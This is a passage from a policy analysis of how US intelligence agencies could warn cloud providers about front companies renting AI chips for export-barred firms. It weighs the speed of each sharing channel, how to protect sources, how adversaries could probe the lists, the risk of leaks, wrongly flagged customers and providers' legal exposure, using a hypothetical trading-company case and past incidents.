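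The staff cuts' effect on speed is hard to estimate, partly because nobody had a good measure of speed before them. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (May 2025) told the Homeland Security secretary that CISA had not assessed its methods for sharing threat information with infrastructure companies. GAO's 2023 review recorded complaints of slow sharing before the cuts, so restoring the lost jobs would not be enough to make sharing fast.

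### Why some warnings arrive within hours

CISA has run a much faster warning programme since early 2023. Criminals who break into a network often wait hours or days before encrypting the victim's files and demanding a ransom. Security researchers and companies that spot the break-in tell CISA, whose staff find the right person at the victim organisation and call them. CISA reported more than 1,200 of these warnings in 2023. The warnings were fast because the tips came from private sources who wanted the victim to know, so nobody had to seek an intelligence agency's approval, and because the victim needed no persuading to protect itself. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the programme also depended heavily on one employee, David Stern, who left in December 2025.

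Freezing a bank transfer is a closer parallel to cutting off a customer. When a business discovers that it has wired money to a fraudster, the FBI can ask the receiving bank to freeze the funds before the fraudster withdraws them. In 2023 the FBI started this process in 3,008 cases, and banks held $538 million of the $758 million at stake. The victim supplies the account number, and the bank can freeze the money first and investigate afterwards. A cloud provider could suspend the trading company's access to its chips in the same way, but the evidence comes from the accountant, and the provider has no victim's complaint to show the customer.

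Agencies can also share secret information quickly when a rule requires it. Under Intelligence Community Directive 191, an agency that learns of a credible and specific threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone must normally warn that person. Officials word the warning to protect the source. The directive does not cover front companies that rent chips, so an official who wants to warn a cloud provider about one has to justify the warning each time.

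### Which channel suits which decision

Small accounts open in minutes and number in the thousands, so only software can keep up with them, and clearances and phone calls can't help. The software can check a customer's name and payment card against public lists, an unclassified feed or a government-held list, if someone has already entered the relevant details. If the CIA approves the trading company's name for release on day 38, automated checks before then will find nothing.

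Negotiating a 2,000-chip order leaves time to share intelligence with the provider. A manager who already has a clearance could read the full report during the negotiations, and an agency contact could tell the provider that the order is worth holding for another week. A government-held list could return an answer on the day the provider asks, although its staff would need to add new names promptly. A tearline would also work if the CIA approved it within about two weeks, but the record of past sharing gives little reason to count on that.

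Late intelligence is most useful when a provider reviews its existing customers. Feeds and tearlines suit these reviews because any provider can use them and a delay of a few weeks matters less. The provider should recheck all its customers whenever a list changes, since a front company that matched nothing in January might match in March. It should also keep the payment details of closed accounts for as long as the law allows. A bank account number that arrives six weeks after the trading company has left could then lead the provider to another front that is still using chips.

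An emergency cut-off requires a standing contact at the agency who can reach someone at the provider with the authority to switch the chips off that night. A clearance helps only if that person already has one. The provider also needs grounds to act, such as a letter from the Commerce Department. Officials could avoid much of the delay by settling the wording beforehand. For example, the CIA could agree in January on the one sentence it would release if the trading company got its chips, while there was still time to debate it.

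## Can it be used without exposing sources or wronging customers?

If the warning about the trading company arrives in time and the screener refuses the order, the barred firm can register another front company within days and apply again under a new name. The firm can also try to find out who informed on it, so before sharing anything, the CIA has to consider how a refusal will look to the firm.

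### What the barred firm learns from a refusal

A refusal reveals more when the provider rarely refuses customers. Suppose the firm's managers think there is a 20 percent chance that US intelligence has identified their front, and that the provider will certainly refuse it if so. If the provider refuses only 2 percent of similar companies for ordinary reasons, a refusal should raise the managers' estimate to about 93 percent. If it refuses 30 percent, the estimate should rise only to about 45 percent (0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3)).

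Several refusals at once remove that cover. Suppose the firm sends five fronts to five providers, and the 20 percent is now the managers' estimate of the chance that US intelligence has identified all five. Even if each provider refuses 30 percent of newcomers, all five would refuse by coincidence only about once in 400 attempts. Five refusals should therefore raise the managers' estimate to 99 percent. They would look for what the five companies share and find the bank account, so using the account number against all five fronts at once is the quickest way to expose the accountant. The CIA might prefer to stop two fronts and leave the other three for later.

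A refusal can also damage an operation that the CIA doesn't know about. According to *JP 3-12*, the US military's doctrine for cyberspace operations, one operation may draw an adversary's attention to a system and jeopardise another capability there that the adversary hadn't noticed. Similarly, if the NSA were listening to the firm's calls, it could lose that access if a refusal made the managers change their phones. Agencies consult one another to avoid this, which adds to the delay before a provider hears anything.

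Agencies have sometimes released secrets quickly without apparent harm. National Intelligence University (2024) cites the rapid declassification before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, which it says helped companies reduce cyber risks while still protecting sources and methods. The university trains US intelligence officers, so it is not a neutral judge. Sources were also easier to protect in that case, because commercial satellites were photographing the Russian build-up and Moscow could think of many ways Washington might have known. If only four people know who owns the trading company, the barred firm could much more easily work out how the agency found out.

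### Refuse now, or leave the account open and watch

US officials call this choice intelligence gain and loss. They weigh what acting on a piece of intelligence would achieve against the future intelligence they might lose. If the provider refuses the trading company, the barred firm loses 4.3 million chip-hours, at least until it finds another supplier, but the CIA may lose the accountant. If the provider serves the company, the agency might learn who logs in, from where, and which other fronts pay from the same account, but the barred firm would get about 336,000 chip-hours for each week the agency watched.

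As a middle course, the provider could offer 200 chips now and the rest when they become available, which is believable because chips are scarce. It could also prolong the negotiations by asking for more documents. The firm would reveal more names and bank details as it tried to satisfy the screener, while getting little computing. However, to monitor the firm this way, the agency would usually need a subpoena or court order for the provider's records.

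The FBI made a similar choice in July 2021, after the Russian criminal group REvil attacked a Florida software company and, through it, between 800 and 1,500 businesses. The bureau had a key that could have unlocked the victims' computers but, according to a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2021), held it back for nearly three weeks to avoid tipping off the hackers before a planned operation against them. REvil went offline on 13 July, before the FBI could act, and the bureau released the key on 21 July (Tech Newsday, *FBI Withheld REvil Decryption Key, Victims Left Panicking*, 2021).

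The delay harmed the schools, hospitals and businesses and produced no operation. The decision to wait may have looked more reasonable beforehand. Schneier notes in *FBI Had the REvil Decryption Key* that other agencies had agreed to the delay and that a government assessment found the harm less severe than officials first feared. We also can't judge from one failure how often waiting works, since agencies rarely publicise the successes.

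### Who should decide

The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, told Congress that agencies make such decisions "as a group, not unilaterally", but the group did not include the businesses whose computers were locked.

A cloud provider would be badly placed to make the choice. It doesn't know that the accountant exists, so it can't weigh the danger to him. It also earns money by waiting, since the trading company's rental is worth about $8.6 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

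The government should therefore weigh the gain against the loss, but the agency that owns the source shouldn't do it alone, because it would feel the loss of the accountant much more than the loss of the chips. The Commerce Department should also have a say, as it already does when the government discovers software flaws. Under a charter published in 2017, a group of agencies that includes Commerce and the NSA decides whether to tell the manufacturer about a flaw or keep it secret for use in spying.

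The provider should still be free to say no. US police sometimes ask a bank to keep a suspicious account open so they can trace the money. Treasury guidance from 2007 says police should ask in writing, give a purpose and an end date no more than six months away, and leave the final decision to the bank. In January 2021 Congress added some legal protection for banks that agree.

Once a cloud provider knew who owned the trading company, the November export rule would bar it from serving the company without a licence. A letter from the police would not be enough. Commerce would have to authorise the rental, presumably in secret, and a provider without a licence should refuse the order. If the CIA wants to watch the account, it has to arrange the licence before it tells the provider anything.

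### Testing the list with applications

The barred firm can also provoke refusals on purpose. It could submit several applications that differ in some detail, such as the director or the bank, and compare the results. From each answer, the firm learns a little more about what the provider, or the agency that supplied the intelligence, knows.

Two MIT students, Samidh Chakrabarti and Aaron Strauss, described this weakness in airport screening in 2002. A terrorist group could send its members on harmless flights, note which ones security searched, and use the others for an attack. They showed that searching the passengers a system flags as suspicious could then catch fewer attackers than searching passengers at random.

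Testing a provider with large chip orders is expensive because each order needs a company, a bank account and somebody willing to sign. Each application also gives the provider more evidence. Small accounts are far cheaper to open, so if a provider checked every one against the secret list and refused matches at once, the firm could test a new front for a few dollars before using it for the 2,000-chip order. It might be safer to let a small account run and stop the company only when it asks for more.

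An employee of a provider can also test a government-held list by entering the trading company as a customer and reading the answer.

### What the defences cost honest customers

A provider can delay acting so that the refusal doesn't closely follow the accountant's last conversation with his managers. But the delay gives the firm more computing time, and it is hard on an honest company that the agency has mistaken for a front. That company could have gone elsewhere if the provider had refused it at the start, but if it is cut off in week five, it may lose a half-trained model and miss a deadline.

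Another defence is to find a true, ordinary reason for the refusal. In the Second World War, when broken codes revealed the route of an enemy convoy, the Allies often made sure the crew saw a reconnaissance plane before the attack. Similarly, the screener can demand contracts that the trading company can't produce. This works only if she regularly asks honest newcomers for the same documents. Most could supply them within days, although some would dislike showing their plans to a cloud company that also builds AI models.

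Refusing more customers to provide cover would be much harsher. In the earlier example, the provider made a refusal less revealing by turning away 30 percent of newcomers instead of 2 percent, so it would refuse 60 out of 200 honest new companies instead of four. Holding a few randomly chosen orders for two weeks would do less harm, though a start-up short of money may not be able to wait.

Limits on queries slow testing. A provider could cap the number of applications from one person, address or bank account, and an agency could cap and record the checks each provider makes. These limits would also catch some innocent behaviour. Hundreds of unrelated start-ups may use the same lawyer's address, and a growing neocloud may suddenly need far more checks than the month before.

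### Leaks after sharing

If somebody leaks the list, the barred firm doesn't need to test it. Microsoft's own warnings may have leaked in 2025. Since 2008 the company has told selected security companies about flaws in its software shortly before it releases the fix, so that they can prepare protection for their customers. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reports that Microsoft notified these companies about a flaw in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Attackers were exploiting SharePoint servers as early as 7 July.

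Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro told Reuters that somebody in the programme had probably used the information. Nobody has publicly proved this, and the attackers may have found the flaw themselves.

US government systems have also exposed shared information. The Homeland Security Information Network carries sensitive but unclassified material to agencies, companies and foreign partners. From March to May 2023, a configuration mistake exposed intelligence on a DHS platform to thousands of unauthorised users (Alger, *Sensitive Intel Exposed*, 2025). Cyware's *A DHS Data Hub Exposed Sensitive Intel to Thousands of Unauthorized Users* (2025) reports totals of 439 intelligence products and 1,525 views, including some by private contractors and foreign nationals.

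Hackers then broke into the network in 2026, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Hackers breached DHS information-sharing network, people familiar say*. The suspicious activity began around mid-to-late May, and *DHS network intrusion was twice ruled a false positive before breach confirmed* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the department twice dismissed it as a false alarm. In *US Department of Homeland Security says it is probing a cyber breach*, Satter (2026) quotes DHS as confirming an incident in an "unclassified legacy information sharing environment", without naming the network. If an agency had sent the trading company's tearline through a portal like this, the hackers could have read it, even if every provider had kept it safe.

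A leaked list can also spread far beyond the person who finds it. The airline CommuteAir left an old no-fly list with names and birth dates on an unsecured server, Lyngaas and Muntean (2023) reported in *TSA investigating how some no-fly list data was exposed on internet*. The hacker who found it warned the airline. Somebody later posted the list on a criminal forum, with more than 1.5 million entries including aliases and duplicates, according to HotHardware's *Hacking Forum Exposes Entire US No Fly List Of Over 1.5M Names*. Even an old list of front companies would be valuable to the barred firm, because it would show which fronts the agency had found and roughly when.

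Clearances should reduce these risks, but cleared companies still make mistakes. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) counts 815 security violations that were open at some point in fiscal year 2025, among more than 12,500 cleared facilities. Most were data spills, which a screener could cause by typing a classified company name into the ordinary customer database.

By September 2025 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had closed 576 of these cases, after an average of about 67 days, while the trading company's rental lasts only about 90. The 67 days cover the investigation, so the information may have been exposed for much less time, and a violation doesn't mean that an adversary read anything. But the count includes only violations that somebody noticed, and GAO also found that the agency carries out less than 40 percent of its required inspections.

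GAO held 12 discussion groups with the agency's field staff. In six of them, participants said that many companies were not running effective programmes against insiders who might steal or misuse secrets. One described a five-person company whose entire programme was "we look at each other". All 12 groups criticised the understaffed centre that oversees about 5,000 facilities with no classified material on site. That centre could end up overseeing a neocloud whose employee reads reports in a government building. The neocloud would hold no classified material, but the employee would still know the trading company's name when she returned to work.

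### Staff and governments abroad

Honest recipients can also be legally required to pass information on. In July 2025 Microsoft stopped sending sample attack code to companies in countries that require them to report software flaws to the government, including China. These companies now get only a general written description, according to Paganini (2025), *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*. A Microsoft spokesperson said the reporting requirement was the reason, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*.

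A cloud provider could end up in a similar position because of its foreign staff. If the screener works in Singapore, a court there might order her to explain why she refused the trading company. The provider could tell only its US staff the reason, but she would then have to deal with the customer without knowing what to look for.

Foreign customers may also wonder what the provider tells Washington. Even if intelligence flows only from the agency to the provider, a company in Jakarta or Paris can't verify that. A provider with business in China could also be sued there for doing what US officials wanted, because China's 2021 anti-sanctions law lets Chinese companies sue those who carry out certain foreign restrictions against them.

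### Unequal access among providers

An agency worried about leaks will want to tell as few providers as possible. Microsoft's programme also limits who gets the earliest warnings. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) reports that most members hear about a fix 24 hours before its release, while a smaller vetted group may hear up to two weeks before. This gives the vetted companies a commercial advantage, because they can protect their customers sooner.

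Cloud providers that receive the intelligence could avoid penalties and advertise themselves as the safer choice, but they would also turn away business. A neocloud that received no warning might win the $8.6 million order that Amazon had refused, and then face an investigation for accepting it. An agency could limit the unfairness by sending every provider the same short warning at the same time, even if only a few could read the full report.

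Excluding risky recipients also has a drawback. Adam Kozy, a consultant on Chinese hacking, told The Wire China that keeping Chinese companies in Microsoft's programme gives the United States more insight into what China can do. He also thought there had been little oversight of which members behaved responsibly. An agency could improve oversight by wording each provider's copy of the intelligence slightly differently, so that it could trace a leaked copy to its source.

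### When the match is wrong

Providers may refuse an honest company that resembles a front, or question it for weeks without explaining why. The company can't see the mistake, so it can't correct it and has nothing specific to appeal against. A customer misjudged by one provider can try another, but if every provider receives the same mistaken warning, the customer may not be able to rent chips anywhere.

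Mistakes on secret lists can last for years, and a two-month-old start-up would not survive that long a wait for a correction. In 2004 an FBI agent filled in a form incorrectly and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the no-fly list. She sued in 2006, and the government resisted partly by arguing that the case involved state secrets. The agent learned of his error only during the lawsuit, and a judge ruled in her favour in January 2014.

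The agency could put an end date on every warning, so that an analyst has to check it again before renewing it. It could also say whether the evidence justifies refusing the customer or only asking more questions. Otherwise a cautious provider will probably refuse, because it would rather lose a legitimate customer than risk prosecution for serving a dangerous one.

### Does US law protect a provider that refuses?

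The provider's legal risk is lowest before it signs a contract. US businesses can generally choose their customers, as long as they don't discriminate illegally or agree with competitors to boycott someone. If the screener refuses the trading company on day 24, the company would have little basis to sue, even if the tip were wrong.

Cutting off a customer in week five is riskier, because the customer can claim the provider broke the contract. Cloud contracts often allow a provider to suspend service if it suspects illegal use, but the provider may have to show why it suspected this. A letter from the Commerce Department saying the rental needs a licence would help a great deal, since courts generally won't make a company perform a contract when that would be illegal.

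The 2015 sharing act offers less help, since it doesn't expressly protect refusals. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* notes that the act does allow companies to take defensive measures against cyber threats. A provider might describe suspending a hacker's account as a defensive measure, but the trading company isn't attacking anything.

US sanctions law offers more protection. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 shields people from liability for what they do in good faith in reliance on the act or on orders issued under it. A provider that blocks a company on the Treasury's sanctions list can use that protection. But the chip rules are based mainly on a separate export-control law from 2018, and a private warning from the CIA is not an order, so a provider that acts on a classified tip alone can't count on the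 same protection.

A cloud provider would also struggle to defend itself in court, because it couldn't show the judge the classified report. Only the government can claim the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of a trial and sometimes ends the case. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a lawsuit against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary accused of helping the CIA fly prisoners to secret interrogations, because a trial could have revealed secrets. The government could seek to have a customer's lawsuit against a cloud provider dismissed on the same grounds. But it might choose not to, since intervening would suggest to the customer that intelligence was behind the refusal. If the case were dismissed, an honest customer would lose without learning what it was supposed to have done.

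Congress could protect providers that refuse a customer in good faith after a written government notice, and have the government compensate customers who turn out to be innocent. Having to pay would give agencies a reason to check their warnings carefully, but they might also send fewer.

### How the approaches compare

A barred firm will notice the refusal however the provider got the intelligence, so all four approaches risk tipping it off. They differ more in who can leak the reason for the refusal, which providers benefit, and whether anyone can catch a mistake.

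| Approach | Risks it lowers | Risks it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearances | Leaks, because few people read the report; mistakes, because they can see the evidence | Unequal access, which favours large US providers; refusals that the provider can't explain in court |
| Tearlines and indicators | Unequal access; refusals that staff can't explain to colleagues | Leaks; many providers refusing the same customer at once; mistakes that readers can't check |
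| Standing partnerships | Mistakes, because a screener can question the analyst; tipping off, because they can plan the timing together | Unequal access; leaks through conversation; antitrust claims if providers discuss a customer |
| Government-held list | Leaks of the full list; unequal access, if every provider can use it | Testing through repeated queries; one mistake affecting every provider; refusals that nobody at the provider can explain |
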